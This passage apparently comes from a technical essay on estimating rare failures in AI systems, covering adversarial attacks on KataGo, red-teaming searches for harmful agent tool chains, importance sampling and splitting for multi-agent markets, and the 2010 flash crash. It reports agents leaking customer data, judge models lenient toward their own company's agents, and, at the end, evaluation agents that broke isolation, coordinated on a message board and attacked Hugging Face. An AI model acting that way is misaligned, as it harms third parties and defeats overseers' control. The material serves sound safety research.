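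The opponent, which amateurs could beat, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. More computation helped only partly. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

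Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. P(c) was apparently close to zero, even though P(failure | c) was close to 1. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. After publication, other players reproduced the attack, which raised P(c). Estimates of how often a configuration occurs are therefore unreliable when people can profit from causing it.

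A search can also stop at the easiest weakness. An earlier opponent had beaten KataGo, when KataGo played without look-ahead, by getting it to end the game too soon. After the researchers added a rule against this, that opponent lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. They then repeated the search and found the ring attack, which exploits a more serious weakness and also worked on the version without the new rule.

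### Repairs that didn't hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding examples of the ring attack to its training, and the original opponent soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each. The second defence alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes local patterns on the board, with a transformer. The last column of the table gives the number of positions the defended program examined before each move, a measure of how hard it was to beat.

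| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Added examples, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, opponent from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, same separately trained opponent | 4% | 4,096 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The opponent in the top row used a new trick that did not involve a ring, and training it took 6% as much computing power as training the program it beat. The others used variants of the ring attack that people find about equally easy to defend against. After nine rounds, the program could beat every opponent from earlier rounds but not a new one. Each repair removed the terms the developers knew about from the sum over configurations and left similar ones in place.

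The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent almost stopped winning when the program examined 4,096 positions, and further training didn't help it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defence, but building one would require ways of finding attacks with much less computation.

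The transformer result matters for systems that rely on different models to avoid shared failures. The transformer network was still vulnerable, and the original opponent won some games against other Go programs without further training. Tseng and colleagues suspect the common cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only against itself.

### Searching for different failures

A search that always pursues the highest score tends to return many versions of one failure. A diversity-driven search divides the possible configurations into cells and keeps the worst example found in each. It makes a slightly changed copy of a stored example, runs the copy, and stores it if it is worse than the current example in its cell.

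MADRID, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied this idea to simulated football. It tested TiZero, a trained system that controls a whole team, by varying the positions of the players and the ball. MADRID scored each position by regret, the gap between TiZero's result and that of another policy playing from the same position. This avoids counting hopeless positions as failures, because no policy does well from them. The search found tactical errors that involved several interacting players, such as unforced own goals. Because the search chose the positions, the number of errors it found is weak evidence of how often such errors happen in ordinary matches.

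Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used similar constraints to test language models in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They required their search to find failures in six categories and penalised repetitive prompts. It found 47 vulnerabilities in one model, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. This is evidence of a better search, but it gives no failure rate, because the count would change with a different number of queries or a finer way of separating vulnerabilities.

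### Lower bounds for natural prompts

Transluce, an AI research laboratory, combined search with a limited frequency estimate in its 2025 work on propensity bounds. It trained one language model to write natural-sounding prompts that would make another model show a specified behaviour. For each prompt, the method calculates a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs, even when the behaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary samples.

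A bound of this kind follows from the importance-sampling formula. Suppose a proposal model always produces the behaviour in response to a prompt, and w is the importance weight of a reply. If the proposal covers every reply that shows the behaviour, the average of w is the behaviour's probability p for that prompt. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

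log p ≥ average of log w.

If half of the replies have a weight of 10^-4 and half 10^-8, the average weight is 5 × 10^-5. The average logarithm to base 10 is −6, which gives a lower bound of 10^-6. The bound is 50 times too low here, but it is less sensitive to a few very large weights, which make ordinary importance sampling unstable. It also holds if the proposal misses some kinds of reply, because including them could only increase p. The tester estimates the average logarithm from samples, so the bound has some sampling error.

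The search can use a lower bound as its objective long before the behaviour appears in ordinary samples. Like SCARCE's guarantee, however, the bound can't show that a prompt is safe. It also applies only to one model's answers to the prompts the search generated, so it isn't a failure rate for a deployed service.

### Harmful combinations of services

Agents with many tools can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for such series in a simulated environment with 914 tools and 30 services, including email, payments and file storage. Each test involved a single personal agent, so the interactions were between services, not agents.

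The search first has a language model list what each tool needs, what it changes and what harm it could cause. It then links one tool to another if the first can provide something the second needs. For example, creating a document makes it possible to share one. This produced 29,367 links, an average of 32 per tool. If every tool had exactly 32 links, there would be about 3 × 10^19 chains of 12 tools, which is still far too many to test. Without the links, there would be 3 × 10^35 possible sequences.

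The search therefore samples chains, starting from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and working backwards along the links. A model then writes a harmless user request that might lead the agent through the chain. If the agent causes harm, the search creates variants of the chain by swapping less important tools for related ones. If a step blocks the agent, the search adds whatever was missing and tries again. Variants of successful chains caused harm in 27.7% of cases, compared with 18.0% for newly sampled chains.

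In one example, a user asked the agent to settle a billing dispute and send a summary to the billing team. The agent collected the customer's address, purchases and refunds, and posted them in a channel that an outside debt collector could read. Each step served the request, but together they leaked private information.

Jung and colleagues tested 250 scenarios on each of four models and counted a scenario as harmful only if two judge models agreed. The table shows how much the result depends on this rule.

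| Agent's model | Claude Opus 5 as judge | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Both agree | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 31.6% | 60.8% |

Across all four models, both judges found harm in 192 of the 1,000 scenarios. Counting every scenario in which at least one judge found harm would more than double that number. Each judge also found less harm than the other did in agents from its own company. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models are too lenient towards similar models, although two judges are too few to show a pattern.

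The 19.2% failure rate was measured on scenarios designed to cause harm. If one real run in a million resembled these scenarios and failed equally often, such runs would contribute about 1.9 × 10^-7 to the failure probability per run. The true share of such runs could be much higher or lower. An operator could estimate part of it from logs, for example by counting how often agents post customer data in channels shared with outsiders.

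Persistence also raised the rate. After the opening request, a simulated user kept sending messages adapted to the agent's replies until harm occurred or the conversation reached its limit. The judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn of only 1.1% of scenarios. Because they assessed whole conversations, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra messages, but a user who sent only the opening request would probably have seen far fewer failures.

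### Covering combinations of settings

A tester can also plan the configurations in advance instead of searching from one failure to the next. A system with 20 settings and five possible values for each has 5^20, or about 10^14, configurations. Many failures may depend on only a few settings, so combinatorial testing aims to include every combination of values for every group of two or three settings.

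Any three settings with five values each have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. A test can include only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 125 tests. Each test also includes one combination from every other group of three settings. Twenty settings form 1,140 such groups, with 142,500 combinations in total. Roughly 1,480 tests of randomly chosen configurations would cover all but about one combination, on average, and a planned set can be smaller. With 200 settings, the random method would need only about 2,360 tests, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations.

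Testing every three-way combination of values can expose failures that ordinary use almost never would. Suppose a failure requires three particular values, each of which occurs independently in one run in a thousand. The combination occurs once in a billion runs, but a complete three-way test set includes it. If the combination always causes the failure, the tester will see it.

The method still misses several kinds of failure:

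- A failure may require four or more particular values. A set of 125 tests can include at most 20% of all four-way combinations and 4% of five-way combinations.
- A combination may cause the failure only sometimes. If it does so in 10% of runs, a single test misses it 90% of the time. Running the whole set 22 times gives a 90% chance of seeing it, at a cost of at least 2,750 runs.
- The cause may not be on the list of settings. The exact wording of a message, the order in which agents act, and what an agent remembers from earlier work are all hard to reduce to five values.

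Coverage also doesn't measure how often failures occur in use, because the tests are designed to include rare values about as often as common ones. A system that fails 1% of these tests could have almost any failure rate in use.

### Unrealistic finds and missed regions

Critics of adversarial search object that many of the failures it finds would never happen in practice. Lee and colleagues judged many of the failures they found to be extremely unlikely. In some, the pilot first flew in the direction opposite to the instruction. In others, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another, and the simulation left out the early warnings that make this less likely in reality. A probability-based search can therefore favour unrealistic events if its model of the world is wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which applied the method to cars, calls for more realistic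 models of sensors and pedestrians and a stricter definition of the event being sought.

Testers can reduce this problem by searching only among inputs that occur in normal use, as Uesato and colleagues did, or by replaying the failures in a more realistic environment. But they shouldn't discard every failure that looks strange, because the search is meant to find rare events. An event with a probability of 10^-9 looks unrealistic to anyone reviewing a few hundred cases, yet it happens most days in a system with 2.5 billion interactions a day. Testers should reject failures that depend on an error in the simulation and keep those that are just unusual. A failure found this way can also reveal a fault that has more common triggers, and it can help testers build a proposal model for estimating the failure's probability.

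The objection about missed regions is harder to answer. An empty search may mean that no failure exists or that the algorithm looked in the wrong places, so Lee and colleagues call their empty searches inconclusive. In X-AgentRed's tests, agents used an average of 41.5% of the available tools, about three times as many as with one competing method, but more than half still went unused.

Starting from different points, rewarding variety and covering combinations each make a search less likely to miss a failure. But setting an upper limit on the remaining probability of failure still requires random tests and the rule of three, and it takes as many of those tests as it would without the search.

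A search that finds no failures provides some evidence that none exist, if the tester knows how likely the search is to find one. Suppose there is an even chance that a failing configuration exists, and the search would find it 80% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that one exists to one in six. The tester can estimate the 80% by planting known failures and counting how many the search finds. This estimate will be too high if planted failures are easier to find than natural ones, which is likely when the same people design both the failures and the search.

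## Applying the methods to systems of many language-model agents

Suppose a company has 100 agents that share a cluster of computers. Each agent has its own jobs and budget, and the agents trade computing hours through messages and a shared ledger. In one of every million runs of this population, the market freezes, meaning that at least 60 agents end up waiting for hours that others have promised but can't deliver. Each promise was reasonable given what the agent making it could see, so the failure isn't in any single message.

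A population run with 200 interactions per agent has 20,000 interactions in total and costs $20 at the earlier illustrative price of a tenth of a cent each. Showing that the probability of a freeze is below 10^-6 takes 3 million runs without a freeze, or $60 million. Measuring the probability to within 10% by naive Monte Carlo takes 100 million runs, or $2 billion.

Searches of preprints since 2025 found no published use of importance sampling or multilevel splitting on interacting language-model agents. The likely performance of these methods on a market of such agents has to be inferred from their formulas and from experiments on simpler systems.

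### Reweighting runs of 100 agents

The importance weight of a population run is the run's probability in the original system divided by its probability in a system altered to make freezes common. Each probability is a product, with one factor for each token an agent writes and one for each random event in the environment, such as a delayed message. If the tester alters only agents, the factors for the environment and for any unaltered agents are the same in both products and cancel out. The weight then depends only on the factors for the tokens that the altered agents write.

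The tester needs token probabilities for that text from both the original and the altered model. A company that sells access to a closed model may not provide them. Even a provider that reports the probability of each token its model writes may not offer enough, because the altered model writes the text and the tester needs the probability that the original would have written it. When a model reasons before answering and the tester can't see the reasoning, the probability of a message is harder to calculate because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that message.

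Suppose the tester has all these probabilities and wants freezes in 10% of runs, which means making them 100,000 times more likely. With 100 agents, the change to each one is small, because if each agent's part in a freeze becomes about 12% more likely, the factors multiply to roughly 100,000.

The variation between weights also multiplies. If each agent independently adds 0.1 to the variance of the log-weight, the total for 100 agents is 10. When log-weights are normally distributed with variance σ², the effective sample size is e^(−σ²) times the actual sample size. Here that factor is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. Half of the estimate then depends on the largest 0.08% of the weights, and a test with 1,000 freezes contains fewer than one of these on average, so most such tests will give an estimate that is too low. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 22 million runs, compared with 100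 million for naive Monte Carlo, and with 115 agents this advantage disappears.

A variance of 0.1 per agent is also optimistic. An agent that writes 50 tokens in each of 200 interactions writes 10,000 tokens in a run. If the tokens' log-ratios are independent, each can have a standard deviation of only about 0.003 to keep the variance at 0.1. The altered model would have to be almost identical to the original except at a few decisive moments.

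Agents also read each other's messages, so one unusual message can shift several agents' ratios in the same direction. A correlation of 0.01 between the agents' log-weights doubles the total variance to about 20, which reduces the effective sample size to about two-billionths of the number of freezes in the test.

### Altering only a few agents

Because the unaltered agents' factors cancel, the tester can reduce the variance by altering fewer agents. With five altered agents and a variance of 0.1 each, the effective sample size is 61% of the actual number of runs. If the five still cause a freeze in 10% of runs, about 1,550 runs give a relative error of 10% and cost $31,000. The other 95 agents can run on closed models.

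To make freezes 100,000 times more likely with only five agents, however, each agent has to be made ten times more likely to play its part. With 100 agents, the increase was only 12% each. The weights will probably vary more as a result. If the variance per agent rises to 1, the test needs about 148,000 runs and costs $3 million, which is still far less than naive Monte Carlo would cost.

Coverage is a more serious problem. If a freeze can begin with any of the 100 agents and the tester always alters the same five, a typical test will miss most freezes that begin with the other 95. The estimate could be 20 times too low and still look precise. To avoid this, the tester can divide the agents into 20 groups of five and sort freezes by which group made the first promise it couldn't keep. The tester then uses a separate proposal model for each kind of freeze and adds the 20 estimates to get the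 total. If all the agents have the same design and role, the tester can study one group and multiply by 20. The method works only if the tester can identify where a freeze began.

Some freezes may require 30 agents to behave slightly unusually at the same time, and altering five agents will rarely produce them. Others may occur when every agent behaves normally but messages arrive in an unlucky order. In a simulated environment, the tester can make such orders more common by changing how the simulator draws delays, without altering any model. The simulator provides the exact probability of every delay, so the weights are easy to calculate even if all the agents are closed models. But freezes that depend on an unlikely choice of words would remain as rare as before.

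### Copying a whole population

Multilevel splitting also works with closed models, because it doesn't alter them or use their token probabilities. In the example, the progress score could be the number of agents waiting for hours, with thresholds at 10, 20 and so on up to 60. Suppose a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next, which gives the required 10^-6 over six levels. With N runs per level, the relative variance is

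6 × (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 54/N.

A relative error of 10% requires N = 5,400, or 32,400 partial runs in total. Even if all of them ran to full length, they would cost only about $650,000.

The tester must be able to copy a population mid-run. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) gives two conditions for this: the simulator can resume from a saved state, and each copy continues with fresh randomness.

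For a single model, the first condition is easy to meet. When Liu and colleagues copied an unfinished answer, they only had to copy its text. A population has 100 separate contexts and memories, a ledger, messages in transit, half-finished programs and timers. The tester can save all of this if it runs inside virtual machines that the tester controls and every part stops at the same moment. If the ledger's saved state is a second older than the agents', a copy may start with a payment that is in the buyer's memory but missing from the ledger. The copy could then freeze because of this mismatch, which the copying introduced.

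The tester can't rewind services outside the test environment. Suppose a run orders extra hours from an outside supplier, then reaches a threshold, where the tester makes ten copies of it. All ten copies share one order, so if one cancels it, the other nine lose their hours too. The copies no longer fail independently, so the calculated error is too small.

When a copy resumes a day later, offers have also expired and logins no longer work. The copy may fail in a way that no uninterrupted run would, or conclude from the jump in time that it is in a test, which could change its behaviour. The tester can give the population a simulated clock, but every tool the agents use has to follow it.

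Real users can't be copied. One person can't continue ten versions of a conversation without remembering the others, and ten different people wouldn't share the same history. The tester would therefore have to replace users and outside services with simulations, which can be copied. The estimate would then apply to the simulated market, and may be wrong for the real one if, for example, the simulated supplier never has an outage.

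Copies may not draw fresh randomness either. They may repeat one another if the tester has fixed the random seed or if a provider returns stored answers to identical requests. They may also affect one another through a shared server or network. Wu and colleagues, for example, were able to send data between two test containers.

Even perfect copying wouldn't help if the failure depended on a rare starting configuration. Suppose a freeze happens in 10% of runs with a configuration that occurs once in 100,000 runs. The overall probability is again 10^-6, but there is a 95% chance that none of the 5,400 starting runs has the configuration, and copying those runs can't introduce it.

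### A precedent from communication networks

López applied splitting to a simulated wireless network in which work queues up when capacity falls. A failure occurred if the delay rose above a limit, 100 milliseconds in the default settings, and stayed there for five seconds. From 0 to 1, the progress score measured the delay as a share of the limit, and from 1 to 2 it measured how much of the five seconds had passed. The thresholds were 0.1, 1, 1.5 and 2.

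Each full run took 1,200 time steps, so a budget of 5 million steps allowed only about 4,167 ordinary runs. The lowest nonzero estimate possible from these runs was 2.4 × 10^-4, which corresponds to one failure among them. With the same budget, splitting produced estimates several orders of magnitude lower. There were too few ordinary runs to confirm the lowest of these.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026), a longer version of the work, puts the method's resolution at about 10^-8. This is the estimate produced by one success in 100 attempts at each of the four levels, but the method cannot measure a probability that small accurately. The algorithm aimed for at least 20 successes per level. According to the paper's formulas, if each level is hard to cross, 20 successes per level give a relative error of about 50% and an estimate that is about 20% too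 high on average. A 10% error in the 100-agent example would require 540 successes at each of the six levels.

The network was also much simpler than a population of agents. Its state consisted of four numbers: the backlog, the capacity, the level of stress and a counter for how long the delay had been too high. A counter like this is one way to handle a failure that depends on the past. In the agent market, the tester could similarly record how long each agent has been waiting, so that the score distinguishes a brief queue from a lasting blockage.

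López and Azarbahram also replaced the simulator with a generative model trained to imitate it on data from 20,000 simulated runs. The model generated the next 16 delays from the previous 64 and could restart from any saved history. Its failure estimates closely matched the original simulator's over the tested range of traffic. With a similar model, a tester would not need to copy real agents, but 20,000 population runs to train it would cost $400,000, with only a 2% chance that any of them included a freeze. López and Azarbahram gave extra weight to training data from near-failures, which helps only if the runs contain some. A model that predicts the number of waiting agents would also miss a freeze that depends on what the agents' messages mean.

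Saved states can be useful even if the probability estimate is poor. When the simulated network reached the delay limit, López ran 25 continuations from that state for each possible response and used them to weigh the risk of further deterioration against the response's cost. Having more responses to choose from often led to better recovery. An operator of the agent market could use states saved just before a freeze in the same way, for example to compare cancelling the oldest promises with stopping all new trades. This comparison needs far fewer runs than estimating how often freezes occur, because every run starts close to a freeze.

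### Measuring how close a population is to failure

The number of waiting agents is a good progress score if freezes build up gradually, but a poor one if the market usually looks normal until a single message sets off a rush of cancelled trades. As with a single model, the ideal score is the probability of failure from the current state. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating this score means summing over every possible continuation. Its value at the start of a run is also the probability the tester wants to estimate.

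Learning a score from examples has the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues could learn one for jailbreaks because they had many successful attacks to use as examples, but the agent market freezes in only one of every million ordinary runs.

For some populations, researchers already have measures of overall risk. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents in a simulated economy, a financial market and a social network. It measured risk in the economy and the market by how much errors in forecasting inflation or market returns varied, and in the social network by how far the agents' beliefs differed. The study used these measures to trace extreme events back to individual actions. A tester could also calculate them at every step and use them as progress scores for splitting. However, the study's five runs per setting all contained an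 extreme event, so they can't show how often such events occur or whether the scores rise early enough to be useful for splitting.

Adding up the agents' individual mistakes may not work as a score. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates in which several agents discussed a question over one or more rounds. They examined 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Individual reasoning errors appeared in 35% of these failed debates and in 35% of the successful debates they examined for comparison. The failed and successful debates differed instead in how the agents dealt with errors together.

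| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether certain group-level problems would appear in the next round, using disagreement, changes of answer and confidence but not the messages themselves. Its output could serve as a progress score for debates. But it was trained on common failures, since nearly half of the debates ended in a wrong answer, and failures that occur once in a million runs may develop differently.

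A tester who isn't sure which measure matters can use several. Liu and colleagues' version of splitting can group runs by more than one feature, such as the number of waiting agents and the age of the oldest promise. But even their best grouping for a single model was only about twice as efficient as naive Monte Carlo.

A progress score also lets the tester extrapolate without copying. The tester could record the highest number of waiting agents in each of 10,000 ordinary runs, fit a line to the tail as Jones and colleagues did for elicitation probabilities, and extend it from one run in 10,000 to one in a million. This would cost $200,000. The extrapolation would fail if the market has a tipping point. Suppose 40 waiting agents are enough to make others hoard their hours, so that the queue nearly always grows to 60. If none of the 10,000 runs reaches 40, the data will not show this change,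 and the line will underestimate the risk.

### Searching among configurations

With just ten yes-or-no settings per agent, 100 agents have 2^1,000, or about 10^301, possible joint configurations. But small combinations of settings are cheap to cover. About 160 random configurations would include all but around one of the 1.3 billion possible combinations of values for three settings. Running each configuration once would cost $3,200.

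Choosing each agent's settings at random almost never produces a population in which all the agents share a setting. Suppose one setting determines whether an agent remembers earlier trades. If the tester chooses it at random for each of 100 agents, nearly every test will have between 35 and 65 agents with memory. A real operator would probably give all 100 agents the same setting, and a freeze might happen only then. The tester should therefore vary the share of agents with each setting as well as the combinations of settings.

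An adversarial search needs a score to decide where to look next, and for a population of agents that score is expensive and noisy. At $20 a run, trying 10,000 configurations once each costs $200,000. Some configurations will score badly by chance, so the tester has to rerun the worst ones before trusting the result. If a configuration freezes in 1% of its runs, the tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one freeze.

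The score may also stay constant over whole regions of the search space, which gives the search no direction to follow. Eshra and colleagues describe this for prompts to a single model, where many neighbouring points in their search space turn into the same tokens. Similarly, changing one agent's instructions in a population may have no effect on the market until enough other agents have changed too.

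The judge has to assess the whole run, because no single agent's output reveals a freeze. In the market, a program could check the ledger for promises that exceed the available hours, but many other systems have no ledger. If 100 agents divide up a research project and each leaves the same check to somebody else, a judge that reads their reports one at a time will find nothing wrong.

### How many runs there are

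The table compares what the methods would need to estimate the probability of a freeze to within 10%. The second row instead shows what would be needed to establish that the probability is below one in a million. The rows for importance sampling and splitting rely on the favourable assumptions above.

| Method | Population runs | Interactions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 100 million | 2 trillion | $2 billion |
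| Test without a freeze | 3 million | 60 billion | $60 million |
| Importance sampling, all 100 agents altered | 22 million | 440 billion | $440 million |
| Importance sampling, five agents altered strongly | 148,000 | 3 billion | $3 million |
| Multilevel splitting | 32,400 partial runs | up to 650 million | up to $650,000 |

Published simulations have far fewer interactions than these estimates would require. AgentSociety, a 2025 simulation of social life, had more than 10,000 agents and about 5 million interactions, as many as 250 runs of the 100-agent market. Splitting could need up to 130 times as many interactions as AgentSociety had in the ideal case, and naive Monte Carlo would need 400,000 times as many.

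When a failure concerns the whole network, simulating more agents doesn't make up for doing fewer runs. OASIS, a social media simulator from 2024, can handle up to a million agents, but a run of that size gives only one chance to see the network fail, even though it gives a million chances to see an individual agent fail.

Collections of failures are also small. MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, contains over 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems. If a type of failure never appeared in 1,600 independent runs of one system, its probability would be below about 0.2% by the rule of three. For the 7,300 debates of Pitre and colleagues, the limit would be about 0.04%. Both collections combine several systems, so neither limit applies to any one of them. The collections are more useful for suggesting which failures to look for and what a progress score should measure.

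### Breaking the failure into measurable parts

If a freeze always begins with one agent's mistake, its probability is approximately

number of agents × chance that an agent makes the mistake × chance that the mistake leads to a freeze.

If each of 100 agents has a 10^-5 chance of making the mistake, and a mistake has a 10^-3 chance of spreading, the chance of a mistake that spreads is about 10^-6. Each factor is much easier to measure than the product. Two recent models of how errors pass between agents are meant to predict such factors automatically.

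Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, developed IE-Prop, which reads a finished run and estimates the chance that each agent's answer is wrong. For every message, it predicts two effects on the receiver's log-odds of error, ln(p/(1 − p)): δ₀ if the sender was right and δ₁ if the sender was wrong. The second can be negative, since a receiver may notice the mistake and correct it. IE-Prop doesn't know whether the sender was right, so it uses its own estimate r of the sender's risk and adds

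(1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

to the receiver's log-odds. It then repeats the calculation for the next agent.

Ganguly and colleagues tested groups of four agents, each a small model with at most 4 billion parameters, on three question-answering benchmarks. They scored the risk estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. In chains of agents, using risk estimates from the whole chain instead of only the previous agent raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. As the paper notes, AUROC measures how well the estimates rank answers, not whether the probabilities are correct, so it would stay the same if every estimate were divided by 1,000.

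Averaging log-odds can also hide an important route to rare failures, in which a sender is seldom wrong but its errors often mislead the receiver. Suppose a sender is wrong once in 1,000 runs, and the receiver's chance of error is 50% when the sender is wrong and about 8 × 10^-7 when it is right. The receiver's true overall chance of error is about 5 × 10^-4. IE-Prop's rule gives 8.4 × 10^-7, about 600 times too low, because one bad case in 1,000 barely changes the average log-odds. Ganguly and colleagues prove a limit on the absolute difference between the estimate and the true probability, but this is little help when the probability itself is tiny. Averaging the probabilities directly avoids the problem and takes little compute for a few senders, but k senders require adding up 2^k cases.

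HalluProp makes its predictions before the agents exchange any messages. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, trained it to estimate each agent's own error risk π from its role and the question, and the chance t that an error passes along each connection. It combines them as

h = 1 − (1 − π) × (1 − t₁h₁) × (1 − t₂h₂) × …,

where h is the agent's final risk and h₁, h₂ and so on are the risks of the agents that send it messages. The formula treats all these sources of error as independent. In groups of three to seven agents, the average AUROC was 0.846, and a prediction took less than a second. Lin and colleagues also used the predictions to choose one agent and give it more cautious instructions. The groups then answered 67.6% of questions correctly on average, compared with 63.5% for the best existing method tested. Errors were still very common, so the results don't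 show how well HalluProp would predict rare ones.

HalluProp's formula also counts some errors more than once when agents talk in both directions. Suppose two agents each make a mistake 1% of the time and pass mistakes on 90% of the time. Each agent's true chance of ending up wrong is 1.9%. HalluProp repeats its calculation to let errors spread, and after three rounds it would give 3.4%. With more rounds, the estimate would rise toward 9.2%, because each agent's mistake comes back to it and is counted as new. Training can partly compensate by learning lower values of t, but those values are no longer the real chances of passing on an error.

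Both models also assume that some agent's answer is wrong, so they don't cover failures in which each promise is reasonable on its own but the promises can't all be kept.

Where a freeze does begin with a recognisable mistake, a tester could measure the factors directly. Importance sampling on a single agent might give the chance of the mistake. The tester can then plant the mistake in otherwise normal population runs to find the chance that it spreads. If that chance is 10^-3, estimating it to within 10% takes 100,000 runs and costs $2 million, a thousandth of the cost of naive Monte Carlo.

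The product is correct only if planted mistakes spread as easily as natural ones. Suppose the market is busy 1% of the time, and in busy periods mistakes are ten times more common and 100 times more likely to cause a freeze. Multiplying the average mistake rate by the average chance that a planted mistake causes a freeze would then give an estimate about five times too low, because natural mistakes are more common when they are more likely to cause a freeze. The tester can correct for this by measuring both factors separately in busy and quiet periods, if the tester knows in advance that market activity matters.

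## What deployed agents and automated markets have shown

Researchers can also learn about rare failures by watching systems that already run far more often than any tester could run them. This needs no proposal model or progress score, and it covers the real mix of inputs and configurations. But a count of failures means little without the number of runs, what someone checked in each run, and what the check could have missed.

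### The flash crash and thousands of smaller ones

Financial markets have the longest record of programs acting on one another's output at high volume. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell more than 5% in under five minutes, then recovered. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the two American market regulators, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

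By their account, a mutual fund company set off the fall when it began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought contracts and quickly passed them on to each other. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program sold faster when volume was heavy. Each program followed its own rule, and the failure came from how they interacted.

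An automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. In the stock market, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments earlier. About 2 billion shares changed hands in the worst 20 minutes, from 2:40 to 3:00 p.m., but over 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price.

People still disagree about the cause of the crash, although the exchanges keep detailed records of orders. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's order was only 1.3% of the day's volume in that contract. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell, and concluded that they made the crash worse but did not start it. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader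 whom the official account had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to placing such orders, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

It is also hard to estimate frequency from one event. One crash of this kind in five years of trading is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about once a year to once in 200 years. Data from later years don't resolve this, because regulators changed the market after the crash by introducing automatic trading pauses for individual shares.

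Smaller crashes are common enough to count. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. Assuming, only for scale, that 5,000 stocks traded each day, a single stock would have one about every 350 trading days on average.

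Johnson and colleagues suggest that these events come from crowding. When many programs react to the same information and have few strategies to choose from, a large group of them will sometimes trade in the same direction at once. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, instead attribute them to market rules. American rules allowed one kind of order to trade through many price levels on one exchange even when other exchanges offered better prices, so a single aggressive trader could cause a crash. The count is compatible with both explanations, but only crowding is a failure of interacting agents.

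### About 700 agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, when agents it meant to keep apart began exchanging messages and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. The share of agents that took part depends heavily on which agents one counts.

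| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | Roughly 1–4% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board as the attack took off | 533 | Over 90% |

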